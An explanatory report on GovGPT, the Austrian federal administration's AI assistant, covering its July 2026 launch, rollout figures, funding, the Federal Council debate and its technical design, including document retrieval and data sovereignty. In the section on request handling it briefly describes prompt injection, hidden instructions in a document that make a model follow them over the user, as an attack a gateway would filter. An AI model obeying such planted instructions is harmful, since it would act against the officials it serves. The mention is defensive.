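# GovGPT, Austria's AI assistant for public servants

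## What Austria announced in July 2026

GovGPT is an AI assistant for Austria's public servants. Officials can ask it to draft letters, summarise long documents or answer questions from files they upload. It runs on the servers of the federal computing centre (Bundesrechenzentrum, or BRZ), the company that runs IT for Austria's federal administration. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, presented GovGPT in Vienna on 20 July 2026 as part of Public AI, the government's programme for shared AI services in public administration.

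Most of what the public learned that day comes from two texts. One is the Federal Chancellery's press release, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), which went out through the Austria Press Agency's (APA) distribution service but for which the Chancellery alone is responsible. The other is APA's own news report on Pröll's press talk, which mostly relays what he told reporters. News.at published this report as *Neue KI-Anwendung soll Verwaltung unterstützen* (2026), and Kurier published nearly the same text as *KI in Verwaltung* (2026), so the two articles count as one source.

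### The launch

On 20 July, Pröll told journalists that Austria wanted to be a pioneer in Europe with GovGPT, and that the government had built something that met the standard of a modern digital state. The same day, he met Federal Chancellery staff, who got to know the tool at a meeting called "Gemeinsam gestalten" (roughly, "shaping things together"), a format in which he consults his employees. They asked questions and said what they needed from the tool, and the Chancellery promised to use their comments as the rollout continued. It also offered a how-to booklet, help with writing requests, and courses at the federal administration's academy.

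Most federal employees had to wait for access to GovGPT. The Chancellery planned to give its staff access in stages between 20 and 23 July. The finance ministry was to begin a staggered rollout on 21 July, and the ministry for labour, social affairs, health, care and consumer protection was to follow on 28 July. The ministries for innovation and for education were preparing for August, with others to come later. APA-OTS mentions that every ministry already had pilot users. The release gives a goal of supporting more than 180,000 federal employees with secure AI applications, while the agency report gives a figure of about 250,000 public employees by the end of the year. Neither text explains the difference.

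The government gave two kinds of reasons for the project, the first being workload. Pröll wants to relieve the administration. He told reporters that 44 percent of public employees will retire within thirteen years and that only half of vacancies will be filled. The Chancellery also cited strain from the pandemic, geopolitical crises and new technical demands. GovGPT is supposed to shorten routine work and make knowledge easier to find.

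The second reason is control over information. An official who pastes an internal draft into a public chatbot sends it to a company outside the administration. The Chancellery described GovGPT as a controlled alternative to such services, which is a reason to use it even if it doesn't save time.

Pröll insisted that AI should not replace the people in the administration but free them for other work. Two days later, Angela Sellner's *Start für KI-Beamte in Ämtern* (2026), in Heute, put the savings first and introduced GovGPT as the first AI help for officials at a time of unfilled posts. The two accounts are compatible, since a tool can leave every current employee in place and still be part of a plan for managing with fewer later. Christine Sumper-Billinger, commercial director of the BRZ computing centre, made roughly that connection in its magazine, *read_it* (2026): unfilled posts are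 meant to save millions, and she called IT an important lever for passing on knowledge and for efficiency.

Pröll also presented GovGPT as a promise kept. He probably meant his promise on 23 June to give modern AI tools to Austria's roughly 375,000 public employees, as reported in APA-OTS's *Pröll zum Tag des Öffentlichen Dienstes* (2026). That group is much larger than the federal workforce, and talks with the provinces and municipalities about using GovGPT were still under way in July.

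### The organisations behind it

The Federal Chancellery, the department of the head of government, initiated GovGPT, according to a project description from FFG (2026), the Austrian research promotion agency. Pröll belongs to the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) and works at the Chancellery as a state secretary, a junior member of the government. His portfolio covers digitalisation, the constitution, the public service, coordination and the fight against antisemitism. He is therefore responsible for both the state's digital projects and public service policy, which helps explain why he presented an IT product as a matter of working conditions.

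The ministries are both customers and co-sponsors. All 13 federal departments support Public AI, according to *Pröll* (APA-OTS, 2026), a Chancellery release of 3 September. They gave GovGPT the role of a central point of access to general-purpose AI in the results paper from their March meeting, which the government's digitalisation platform published (Digital Austria, 2026). Other Public AI tools have narrower jobs. KI-SUN, for example, uses more than 6,000 pages of training material to answer questions, and another application is meant to help ministries answer questions from members of parliament.

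The July release calls GovGPT the programme's first application inside the administration, although the BRZ had described KI-SUN as already available in June. GovGPT may well be the first application that the government launched for general use under the Public AI name.

The BRZ supplies the technology. It develops and operates IT systems for the federal administration and, according to its *Fakten und Zahlen* (2024), has one of the largest data centres in the country. GovGPT is an adapted version of the BRZ's existing AI portal, the BRZ KI-Portal, so the Chancellery's statement that GovGPT was developed specially for the federal administration does not mean it was built from scratch. The assistant runs on "LLM as a Service", the BRZ's shared installation of language models, which other government applications can also connect to. According to the record of the Bundesrat (2026), Pröll told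 the upper house of parliament on 3 June that this service had been running since the beginning of the year and that the infrastructure was fully in Austrian hands.

Pröll told journalists that GovGPT currently uses a language model from the French company Mistral AI. The Chancellery's release does not mention Mistral. A French supplier fits the government's earlier plans, since the cabinet paper from Digital Austria had specified European language models for the BRZ's service.

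### What a language model does

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers written requests by producing text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers it uses to calculate predictions, to make the correct token more likely. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

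When an official sends a request, the model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The text of an uploaded document becomes part of the model's input, which changes the answer without changing the model's parameters, so an assistant can work with a confidential file without anyone training a model on it.

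Many AI companies keep their models' parameters, also called weights, private, and customers send requests to the companies' servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. Requests can then stay inside the user's own data centre, and the model's developer need not see them. Developers of open-weight models often still keep the training texts secret. Mistral has published a number of open-weight models but also offers others on commercial terms. Pröll named Mistral, but the agency did not report him naming a particular model, so it is unclear from the launch accounts which kind GovGPT uses.

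The main weakness of language models is that they produce likely sentences, which are not always true. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support, such as a reference to a court ruling that does not exist or a real figure given for the wrong year. Giving the model a document to work from usually helps, because the correct information is then part of its input, but the model can still leave out a condition or mix up two passages. These mistakes are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as the rest of the answer.

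### Three functions and one ordinary task

The Chancellery lists three functions: a free chat, summaries of long documents, and knowledge libraries that users build themselves. The following invented example illustrates how they differ. A ministry official has received a 60-page evaluation of a housing subsidy and has to brief her head of department on it in the afternoon.

She might start by uploading the report and asking for a one-page summary of its main findings, the costs and the recommendations. This gives her an overview and a first idea of which chapters to read in full. Asking only for "a summary" would give the model no indication that her superior mostly cares about the budget.

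Her head of department will probably also want to know whether any of this is new. The 60 pages alone may not answer that, so the official sets up a knowledge library. Unlike a summary, which shortens one text, the library lets her ask questions about several documents together and compare them. She adds the previous evaluation, the funding guidelines and the minister's last answer to parliament on the subject, then asks which recommendations from the previous evaluation appear again in the new one.

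The free chat works without a document. The official can paste in her notes and ask for a clearer opening paragraph, or for five critical questions that her superior might raise. The Chancellery mentions drafts, ideas and first analyses as typical uses. The chat is the riskiest of the three functions for factual questions. If she asks which section of the law governs the subsidy without supplying the text, the model answers from what it learned in training and may cite a section that does not exist.

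Suppose the one-page summary gives the cost of the subsidy as 40 million euros a year, when the figure in the report is 40 million over four years. The sentence looks correct, so the official will catch the mistake only if she checks the table in the report. Checking every figure this way takes up some of the time the summary saved, but if she skips the check, the wrong number goes into the briefing under her name.

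### What the government promised

The Chancellery said in its release that the BRZ processes requests and uploaded documents on its own AI infrastructure, and that the data do not go to third parties and are not used for training. It also said that technical safeguards support secure and lawful operation, but did not describe them. Pröll added in his press talk that Mistral gets no access to the administration's data and that the system's design allows the government to change suppliers later.

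Some operators of public chatbots use conversations to train later models, and parts of a confidential text could in principle resurface in answers to other people. The Chancellery rules out such training for GovGPT. This promise does not conflict with the tool's feedback function, through which staff can report their experiences, but the release does not specify whether a report includes the conversation it refers to. The release also does not state how long the BRZ keeps chats and uploads before deleting them. These are ordinary questions for any office system, and whether the promises hold technically depends on such details.

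The government made no promises about accuracy, and its release contains no error rate or test results. It makes staff responsible for checking what the AI produces and putting it in context. Roland Ledinger, the BRZ's other managing director, made the same point in June, when he told BRZ's magazine that a human must always make the final decision about the result. The rule is clear enough and keeps a named official answerable for every text, but the release does not specify how thorough the check should be or whether a summary for internal use needs as much care as a letter to a citizen.

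Pröll also announced what would come after GovGPT. A chatbot called "ida", for users of the state's digital identity ID Austria, was due at the end of July, and APA-OTS lists it as in use by early September. The larger step for officials is AI inside the ELAK, the electronic file system in which federal authorities keep and process their cases. The Chancellery announced its start on 26 September in APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), with a rollout lasting until the end of 2026. GovGPT works with documents users choose to upload, whereas the new functions apply the model directly to the official file.

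### The available evidence

As of early December 2026, no independent evaluation of GovGPT appears to be public. Public AI has won two prizes, the eGovernment competition on 3 September and the eAward, which the Chancellery announced on 11 September (APA-OTS, *Pröll*, 2026). Both went to the programme and the BRZ's model service, and the eGovernment jury used criteria such as innovation and transferability, which don't test whether GovGPT's answers are correct. The evidence on the tool consists mainly of government papers, access figures and technical descriptions from the organisations that run it. Independent Austrian work predates the launch. The Court of Audit published its audit of AI in the federal administration in June 2025 (Rechnungshof, 2025), and Allhutter, Fischer and colleagues (2026) completed their study for parliament, *Digitale Transformation der öffentlichen Verwaltung in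 Österreich*, a month before Pröll's presentation. Trials of similar assistants and the experience of other governments can suggest what to expect from GovGPT, though they involve different tools and offices.

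## What government papers and access figures show

GovGPT grew out of concern about dependence on foreign technology. In 2025 the Austrian cabinet adopted two papers on digitalisation. The first developed an older programme, the Digital Austria Act, into a joint strategy for the whole government. The second, adopted in November, contained eleven measures to strengthen digital sovereignty, meaning the state's ability to run, inspect and replace its digital systems without depending on an outside supplier. The measures included trustworthy AI, secure cloud services and open alternatives to commercial software. The government also committed to reporting to parliament every six months, and the governing parties asked for such reports in a motion on 12 December (Parlament Österreich, 2025).

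GovGPT's functions seem to go back to a survey in which the ministries collected possible uses of AI. The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt) reported the result in *Public AI Initiative zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026), the cabinet paper of 19 March that launched Public AI. The ministries wanted nearly the same general functions: a free chat, summaries and translations of documents, and knowledge bases that users build themselves. The Chancellery concluded that one shared service could meet these needs for everyone. At launch, GovGPT offered all of these functions except translation, which APA-OTS listed in July among the programme's later projects.

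Much of the technology existed before the cabinet discussed Public AI. KI-SUN, the assistant for training material, had been available to federal employees since December 2024, according to APA-OTS, and the BRZ's model service was already running. The March paper therefore gave political backing to systems the BRZ had already built or was building, and was mainly meant to get 13 ministries to use them.

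The name GovGPT is absent from the cabinet paper but appears in Digital Austria's *Ergebnispapier des KI-Konklaves 2026* (2026), the results of an AI meeting the government held in Tulln, near Vienna, on 18 and 19 March. Participants agreed that officials should reach AI applications through the federal service portal. There, GovGPT would offer general-purpose AI and quality-assured functions labelled "PRO", with rules on who may use what. The Chancellery did not mention a PRO level when it launched the tool in July.

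The Tulln roadmap has eight items. Five are tools, including GovGPT and AI in the ELAK, and the other three are a hackathon and two plans to add AI to existing prizes. None has a date or a target number of users. A task force of the ministries' chief digital officers is supposed to review progress, risks and next steps regularly, but the participants did not commit to publishing its reviews.

### What binds the ministries

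In the binding part of its paper, the cabinet instructed ministers to start on the next steps immediately and asked Pröll to coordinate them. It set no deadline and named no consequence for a ministry that does little.

The wording is softer on whether ministries must use the shared system. The government used the German verb "anhalten", which here roughly means "urge". It urged all ministries to use the shared infrastructure and develop it together, and to connect any AI application they build or buy to the BRZ's model service where possible. An Austrian chancellor cannot order other ministers to run their departments a certain way, which helps explain the careful wording.

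The government was firmer about applications that the whole federal administration already shares. AI functions in the ELAK, for instance, will run on the BRZ's infrastructure, and the paper offers no alternative. The armed forces have some freedom to use their own applications because of their special security needs. Each ministry, not the BRZ, remains responsible for the content and decisions it produces with AI, even when it uses a shared tool.

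Some ministries already had their own AI tools. Under the cabinet paper, a ministry should keep using an existing system if thrift requires it and the system meets legal, security and organisational requirements, but it has to connect the system to the wider government architecture through standard interfaces. Over the system's life cycle, the ministry should plan to move to the shared service so that the state does not pay twice for licences and operation.

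If a ministry bought a summarising tool in 2025 on a three-year licence, it could probably keep the tool until 2028 and then switch, because dropping it in 2026 would waste money. The cabinet paper sets no deadline for completing such changes and does not specify who decides whether an old tool is still good enough. A ministry that prefers its own tool could use this exception for quite a while.

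The results paper from Tulln also favours shared infrastructure but puts little added pressure on ministries to use it. Under its first principle, "Shared-Service-First", ministries should build new AI uses primarily on the common infrastructure. Digital Austria describes the agreed points as a common approach, and the task force prepares proposals for a conference of the ministries' top officials. The ministries coordinate as equals, so the approach depends on their wanting to take part. In July, the Chancellery said that all of them did.

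### Who pays

No public paper on the programme seems to give a price for GovGPT. According to the Bundeskanzleramt, the ministries pay for Public AI from their regular budgets, with no additional demands on the federal budget. Ministries that pay for computing hardware, BRZ staff and training therefore have less to spend on other things. The government expects shared use to save money overall, but it published no estimate of how much.

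The cabinet did not decide how to divide the costs. It asked the Chancellery to develop a charging model with the ministries and the BRZ, and set conditions for it. Charges should follow transparent rules on usage and assign costs to whoever causes them, a principle from federal budget law. Prices should be competitive with the market. Ministries should get flexible terms for individual services, but no blanket right to opt out.

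The last condition limits exits because each departure raises the cost for the ministries that remain, which can lead more of them to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the infrastructure costs 10 million euros a year however many people use it, and ten ministries split this equally, paying 1 million each. If four leave, the other six have to pay about 1.67 million each, and some of those will then want to leave as well. With exits limited, the financing rules may bind ministries more tightly than the government's appeal to use the shared system.

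The choice of payment model will affect how officials use GovGPT. If ministries pay for each request, they have a reason to limit use or restrict it to certain staff. A flat fee per ministry removes that reason and lets the ministry add accounts at no extra cost, whether or not anyone uses them. The Chancellery's releases on Public AI from July to September do not mention a finished payment model.

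On 13 March, six days before the date of the cabinet paper, the Green member of parliament Süleyman Zorba and colleagues sent the chancellor 18 questions on digital sovereignty, none of them about GovGPT. Stocker (2026), the chancellor, answered on 13 May. When asked whether the BRZ's service for language models already existed, he referred to the finance minister's answer to a parallel inquiry. His answer gave no sums of money, though he wrote that a complete switch to sovereign systems would take considerable money and staff.

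His answer may also help explain why prices are hard to find. The Chancellery prefers to commission the BRZ through an in-house award, which under procurement law lets a public body hire a state-controlled company without inviting competing bids. This is quick and keeps data with a state-controlled company, but it produces no rival offers to compare the price with. It would be easier to check whether the price is competitive, as the cabinet demands, if the government published the charging model and a comparison with commercial products.

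### The debate in the Federal Council

The Federal Council, the upper house of parliament, debated digital sovereignty on 3 June, almost seven weeks before the launch. Pröll (2026), standing in for the chancellor, compared dependence on foreign software with Europe's earlier dependence on imported oil and gas, and argued that whoever depends blindly on others can be blackmailed. He spoke only briefly about GovGPT, saying that its rollout had been under way since May and that it replaced isolated solutions through which sensitive data could leak. He also admitted that moving individual systems to sovereign alternatives would take three to five years.

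His own party, the ÖVP, supported him. In a speech recorded by Parlament Österreich (2026), the ÖVP's Harald Himmer argued that European companies had each made sensible decisions when they outsourced IT services, but that Europe as a whole had lost power to American firms. Criticism came mainly from the two opposition parties that spoke, the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) and the Greens.

For the FPÖ, Gradwohl (2026) called for working internet and mobile networks in rural areas before grand strategies. He defended a right to live without digital services and complained that people with a problem end up with a hotline or chatbot. His most relevant point for GovGPT was that bad processes remain bad when digitised. An assistant that summarises a 60-page file saves less work than a reform that makes 40 of the pages unnecessary. In the cabinet paper, the government did promise to clean up administrative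 processes while introducing AI, but it did not specify which ones.

Jagl (2026), for the Greens, accused Pröll of making many announcements with little behind them. Her main example was the first six-monthly progress report. Pröll had just told the chamber that the government had sent it to parliament the week before, on time. Jagl replied that it had been due in mid-May and her party had not seen it. The chancellor's written answer had given the end of May as the likely date, which fits Pröll's account better. Both could be right about whether the report had arrived, if parliament had received it but not yet passed it on to members.

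Jagl's complaint about money is harder to dismiss. The Greens had asked how much the administration pays American companies such as Microsoft and Google, and she said the government replied that the exact amount was too complex to state. Himmer interrupted to ask whether collecting the figure would itself be bureaucracy, and what she would do with it. The figure could help show whether Austrian alternatives save money. Without knowing what the administration pays now, nobody outside government can test the claim that shared services reduce costs.

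She also pointed out that Austria still had no national authority to supervise AI, although EU law required one by August 2025. Stocker had already addressed this in May, when he wrote that ministries were coordinating a draft law. Deutsch (2026) also raised the missing authority on behalf of the liberal NEOS, a party in the governing coalition. She added that federal, provincial and other public bodies often buy separate software for the same job, at unnecessary cost. Her argument supports the shared approach behind GovGPT.

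Pröll did not reply to any of the critics in the chamber. Parlament Österreich's *Digitale Souveränität*, the record that opens the debate, lists an optional second statement by the state secretary after the first round of speakers, but the president of the chamber went straight from Gradwohl to the next speaker, and the debate ended after Deutsch. The stenographers noted that Jagl talked to Pröll at the government bench after her speech. Jagl, Gradwohl and Deutsch did not mention GovGPT, so the debate reveals little about what the parties think of it.

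The view of staff representatives is missing too. In March, the government promised to involve them and to take employees' needs into account when introducing AI. The Chancellery did not publish what its employees asked for at the July launch meeting, and its releases on GovGPT quote neither staff representatives nor the public service union. Their views would be useful because they may see risks that ministries have little reason to advertise, such as managers expecting the same work from fewer people.

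### How many people have access

The government has described the start of GovGPT in different ways. On 3 June, Pröll said the rollout had been under way since May. On 23 June, according to APA-OTS, he promised to roll the tool out to all federal employees in July. But the launch on 20 July only began a gradual rollout. The May rollout probably refers to the pilot users the Chancellery mentioned at the launch.

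Under the July schedule, the Chancellery and two ministries were to start that month, while two more ministries prepared to start in August. On 26 September, according to APA-OTS, GovGPT was available to about 20,000 federal employees, and further ministries had yet to follow. The rollout therefore fell far short of what was promised in July. The Chancellery did not break the figure down by ministry, so it is unclear which ministries kept to the schedule.

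How far along 20,000 is depends on the total. Three totals are in circulation, and they refer to different groups of people.

| Total | Who it covers | What the promise was | Share with access on 26 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 180,000 | Federal employees | Support from "secure AI applications", with no date | 11% |
| About 250,000 | Public employees, not defined further | Support from GovGPT by the end of 2026 | 8% |
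| About 375,000 | All public employees in Austria | Modern AI tools in the coming years | 5% |

The figure of 180,000 comes from the Chancellery and is the most sensible benchmark for a tool made for the federal administration. However, the goal attached to it is vague because it refers to secure AI applications in general. The Chancellery already counts about 180,000 people as having access to KI-SUN, so on a literal reading, the government had reached its goal before GovGPT started.

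News.at reported the 250,000 figure as a target, while Kurier gave it as an upper limit ("up to" 250,000). The figure exceeds the federal workforce, which is somewhat more than 180,000. Reaching it would require up to 70,000 people from elsewhere, such as provinces, municipalities or other federal organisations. The Chancellery was still only talking to these bodies about using the tool in July.

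If all 20,000 people with access on 26 September had gained it in the 68 days since 20 July, the average was about 290 a day. At that pace, about 48,000 people would have access at the end of the year. Giving access to the remaining 230,000 people in the 96 days to 31 December would have required about 2,400 a day, eight times the earlier pace. Covering only the 180,000 federal employees by then would have required about 1,700 a day.

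These averages are only a rough guide. Some of the 20,000 were probably pilot users who had access before July, in which case the real pace was slower. Ministries also join one at a time, and a large one can add many thousands of people within days, so projecting the summer pace into winter could give a figure that is far too high or far too low. As of early December, the Chancellery does not appear to have published a newer figure, so the September number is still the best available.

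Access also differs from use. An official with access to GovGPT may never open it, or she may try it twice and return to her old habits. In an invented ministry with 1,000 accounts, suppose 600 people log in at least once, 250 come back every week and 100 use the tool for a substantial part of their work. A press release could correctly report any of these four numbers. Only the last two give an idea of whether the tool has changed how people work, and even these do not show whether the work got better or faster.

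Better figures would probably be easy to produce. The cabinet paper calls for traceable logging on the shared infrastructure, so the BRZ should be able to count active users and requests without reading anyone's conversations. Weekly user numbers, split by ministry and function, would be much more informative than the number of accounts. The six-monthly reports to parliament would be a natural place to publish them. If the government is keeping to that schedule, the second report was due around the end of November.

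KI-SUN is a reason to be cautious about access figures. The Chancellery has repeatedly said that it is available to about 180,000 people, and Stocker described the same number as its target group, but neither account gives the number of people who ask it questions. In September, more than a year and a half after KI-SUN started, its reach still appeared only as the size of the workforce.

### ida and AI in the ELAK

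Two other applications run on the same model service as GovGPT, and the government often mentions all three together. The first is ida, a chatbot for citizens. The Chancellery had announced it for the end of July, but it started on 10 August. People can use it on two government websites and in the ID Austria app to ask, for example, how to register for a digital identity or report a change of address.

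The chatbot answers from the published content of those two websites and shows which pages it used. It has no access to personal accounts, files or ongoing proceedings, and it cannot submit an application or give legally binding information. APA-OTS reported that specialists had tested ida for several weeks with more than 4,600 queries. The Chancellery has disclosed less than this about testing GovGPT. It did not publish how many of ida's answers were correct, but it warned that they could still be incomplete or wrong.

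The Chancellery was also more precise about how it handles data than it had been for GovGPT. It stores cleaned-up chats with ida for at most 90 days, for quality control and to answer people who ask what data it holds on them. Later, ida is supposed to guide people through whole procedures and submit applications once the user has confirmed them. The government wants to amend the law on administrative procedure to provide the legal basis for this.

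The second application is the AI inside the ELAK, where officials get three kinds of chat. One answers questions about operating the ELAK, using its official guides. Another searches the documents in a shared team folder. The third answers questions about a particular case file, which should help someone who takes over a sick colleague's case and has to find the deadlines quickly. Freedom of information requests are another likely use, since they can involve many documents.

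On 26 September, the Chancellery presented this as the first time that AI was part of the ELAK. The BRZ's *Der ELAK wird intelligent* (June 2026) says that the same three assistant functions had existed since the end of 2025, but describes the rollout to the first customers as still planned. Both accounts can be true if the BRZ had finished a working version in late 2025 and ministries only began to receive it for general use the following autumn. In that case, the September news was the rollout of functions that were already about nine months old.

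The schedule had also slipped. In July, the Chancellery expected to start the rollout with its own staff at the end of August. In late September, it announced a start "in the coming weeks" but still aimed to finish by the end of 2026, leaving about three months to introduce the functions across the ministries and other participating bodies.

The BRZ advertises that the system can analyse 50 files at once and process 1,000 pages a minute. These figures describe speed and capacity, but not the accuracy of the summaries. The difficulties the BRZ listed included connecting the AI to the highly secured ELAK network and assembling suitable data to test its quality, which the BRZ called indispensable for tuning the system. Results from these tests would be among the most useful things the government could publish, because summarising case files is close to what officials do with GovGPT.

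One tool in preparation is supposed to help check receipts from the roughly 1.3 million business trips that federal employees make each year, with a trial by the end of 2026. Another will transcribe meetings. Transcription was also one of the ideas from Tulln, but the participants had marked its financing as still open, and the September release does not mention who pays for it now.

### Two awards

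Public AI won the first of its two September prizes in the eGovernment competition, which the consulting firm BearingPoint and the network equipment maker Cisco organise for projects from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The Chancellery and the BRZ entered it jointly and came first in a category for progress through AI and modern infrastructure. The jury, drawn from research, business and the media, considered innovation, transferability, usefulness and relevance to society, according to APA-OTS.

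The jury for this prize could judge GovGPT's plan and infrastructure, but hardly the experience of thousands of users. The Chancellery mentioned the nomination in its launch release of 20 July, so the organisers had chosen the nominees before the general rollout began. Most federal employees still had no access when the jury's decision became public on 3 September.

The second prize, the eAward, comes from the specialist publisher Report and its partners in business and administration. It is meant for digital projects that are especially useful to customers, and a jury of experts from IT, media, consulting and education picks the winners. Public AI won in the category for services and processes. APA-OTS also named KI-SUN and the ELAK functions as nominees in other categories but reported no win for either. It listed no separate nomination for GovGPT.

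## How GovGPT works and how much of it Austria controls

Most of GovGPT's work happens behind the chat window, in systems that the BRZ also uses for other government applications. A French company made the language model. The BRZ and the Chancellery have described the main parts but do not appear to have published a complete technical description, so some of the connections between the parts are inferred here.

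### The path of one request

Suppose the official with the housing report wants GovGPT to turn her notes into a clear paragraph. She starts in her browser at the federal service portal. According to Digital Austria, the ministries chose this portal in Tulln as the central entrance to AI applications. She probably logs in through PortalAustria, the BRZ's single sign-on system, which lets her open every application she has rights to after one login. The system has more than 125,000 users and an average of 350,000 logins a day, according to BRZ's *PortalAustria*. No public source seems to confirm that GovGPT uses it, but a separate login for one tool would be odd when the BRZ already runs a shared one.

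She then reaches GovGPT's interface, the program that displays the chat and accepts uploads. It is an adapted version of the BRZ's own AI portal. The underlying software is reportedly Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can install on their own servers. The only source for this is an item on a news aggregator, *Austria Rolls Out GovGPT AI Platform Using Mistral and Open WebUI*. The claim is plausible, since *F&E Dienstleistung „Wissenschaftliche Vorbereitung eines LLMs für die öffentliche Verwaltung“* (Krenn, Moser and colleagues, 2026), a study for Austria's innovation ministry, gives Open WebUI as an example of such an interface. Neither the BRZ nor the Chancellery appears to have confirmed it.

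The interface passes her request to LLM as Service. BRZ's *Technologie am Radar* (2026), the June issue of its magazine, reports that this service runs in the BRZ's own data centre, on a container platform. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so the BRZ can start extra copies when many officials send requests at once. Several organisations can share the service while their data stay separate. The BRZ encrypts data during transfer and in storage, and keeps audit logs of system activity. The model needs readable text, so this encryption does not normally hide a request while the model is processing it, and confidentiality also depends on who at the BRZ may look into the running system.

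Systems of this type often have a gateway between the applications and the models. In the design that Krenn and colleagues propose for the administration, the gateway chooses a model for each request, counts tokens for billing and filters out attacks such as prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document so that the model follows them instead of the user's. A gateway would be the obvious place for the technical safeguards that the Chancellery promised at the launch, and it could supply the usage figures that the ministries need for their payment model. Whether the BRZ built its service this way is not public.

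The official's prompt finally reaches Mistral's language model, and the answer goes back to their browser. Neither the government nor the BRZ appears to have disclosed the exact model, its size or the chips it runs on.

Chat software usually sends the model standing instructions, such as to answer in German, along with the official's new message. It also resends the earlier messages each time, because a language model keeps no memory between requests. If GovGPT works like other assistants, the chat history is stored in a database at the BRZ, not in the model, and the BRZ can delete it like any other record.

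### Searching a library of documents

APA-OTS does not explain how the knowledge libraries work, but GovGPT almost certainly uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the document passages that best match a question and gives them to the model with the question.

A hypothetical library of 40 documents, each with 25 pages of 500 words, would contain about 500,000 words. Sending all of them to the model with every question would be slow and expensive, even if the model accepted an input that long. The software therefore splits the documents into passages when the official uploads them. At 300 words per passage, this library would produce about 1,670 passages.

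A second, smaller model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When the official asks a question, the same small model turns the question into a vector too, and the software compares it with all the passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector, p is the passage's vector, q · p is the result of multiplying their numbers in pairs and adding the products, and |q| and |p| are the vectors' lengths. A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first for money and the second for building safety. A question about income limits might be (0.9, 0.1), a passage on household income (0.8, 0.2) and a passage on fire doors (0.1, 0.9). The income passage scores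 0.99 and the fire door passage 0.22. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and people usually cannot tell what any single one means.

Many systems then use another model to read the question together with each of the best candidates and improve their ranking. If the eight best passages go to the language model, it receives about 2,400 words, or 0.5 percent of the library. It writes its answer from these passages and from what it learned in training.

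This works well for a question such as "What is the income limit for a family of four?", because the answer is probably in one passage with wording similar to the question. It works badly for "How many of these documents mention the income limit?" Eight passages can come from at most eight documents, so at least 32 of the 40 are left out, though the model may still give a number. "Which documents do not mention accessibility?" is harder still, because no passage contains the answer. To answer the last two questions properly, the software would have to go through all 40 documents and combine the results.

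The official's earlier question about which recommendations from the old evaluation reappear in the new one is somewhere in between. If both reports list their recommendations on one page, retrieval will probably find both lists. If the recommendations are spread over ten chapters, the model may compare only some of them and present the result as complete.

The way software splits the documents strongly affects the answers. One passage might contain the rule that households earning less than 40,000 euros qualify, and the next the exceptions. If only the first passage reaches the model, the answer is wrong even though the model reproduced its source correctly. Krenn and colleagues consider splitting and the choice of vector model the most important influences on quality. For administrative documents, they consider splitting by chapters or meaning clearly better than cutting at a fixed length.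 They also warn that retrieval reduces hallucinations only if the sources are reliable, the search finds the right passages and the answer sticks to them. A library that contains both the 2023 and the 2026 funding guidelines can be an unreliable source without anyone noticing.

The BRZ has apparently not published how GovGPT splits documents or how many passages it sends to the model. It is also unclear whether GovGPT shows officials the passages behind an answer. The BRZ described such a feature for another application, the planned assistant for parliamentary questions. An official would upload the inquiry, and the system would draft an answer to each question and list the sources beside it, with quotations where available, so that the official could check claims quickly without searching the file again.

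### KI-SUN as a real case

The BRZ's assistant KI-SUN uses document retrieval on a much larger collection. Federal personnel management runs on about 60 applications based on software from the German company SAP. The instructions for these applications fill more than 7,000 pages in some 170 documents, according to BRZ's *SAP-Personalmanagement mit KI inside* (2026). Under the same assumptions as above, that is 3.5 million words or about 11,700 passages, of which eight make up less than 0.1 percent.

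KI-SUN may still give better answers than many small private libraries. Its users mostly need to know how to do one thing in one program, which a passage in the manual probably explains, and specialists prepared the documents. In GovGPT, officials choose the files themselves, and nobody else necessarily checks whether they are current or complete.

Differences between ministries' rules are harder to handle. Two passages can contradict each other and both be correct, because one applies in the finance ministry and the other in the education ministry. The BRZ says KI-SUN takes these differences into account but does not explain how. One way would be to search only the documents that apply to the user's ministry.

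The fact sheet's figure of more than 120,000 users probably covers people who work with the SAP programs, while the Chancellery's figure of 180,000 includes everyone entitled to use the assistant. The BRZ describes the answers as factual and high-quality but gives no error rate.

KI-SUN can switch between language models depending on the task and the security it requires. This matters for GovGPT because it means the BRZ has already built an application that does not depend on one model. The BRZ is also testing agents, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own, so that KI-SUN can later perform tasks for its users. Errors would then have larger consequences, because a wrong entry in a personnel system does more harm than a wrong explanation of how to make one.

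### What "sovereign" means at each layer

Austria's independence from outside suppliers differs between the layers of GovGPT, although the government calls the whole system sovereign. It is greatest for the data and their operator, the BRZ. The state controls the BRZ, which reports in its magazine that it processes sensitive data only in its own data centre.

A data centre in Vienna would offer less protection if an American company ran it. Krenn and colleagues warn that American cloud companies fall under the US CLOUD Act, which gives US authorities access to data even if the servers are in the EU. The BRZ also had some earlier experience from SecuredGPT, a project that included police instructions on cybercrime. In that project, the Austrian company Cortecs planned to move its language model software from a protected European cloud to the BRZ. According to the FFG project description, officials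 would use ChatGPT at considerable risk without a safe alternative.

Austria probably also has a good deal of control over the interface, since the BRZ adapted it from its own portal and can presumably change it again. How fully the BRZ can inspect the components depends on the underlying software, which it has not named.

A downloaded language model consists mainly of a large file of numbers. The BRZ's software uses these numbers to calculate an answer, much as a spreadsheet program calculates with the figures in a table. This does not require a connection to Mistral. The company would see officials' requests only if another part of the system sent them out, for example a program that reports usage data to its maker. Krenn and colleagues therefore recommend a firewall or complete separation from the internet. The risk grows when an assistant can search the web or call other services, because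 each of these tools can send data out of the system.

Only the aggregator's item describes GovGPT's models as open-weight, and companies can also license closed models to run on a customer's own servers. If Austria's relationship with Mistral broke down, a permissive licence would let the BRZ keep using its copy indefinitely, whereas it might have to stop when a commercial contract ended, even with the file still on its servers.

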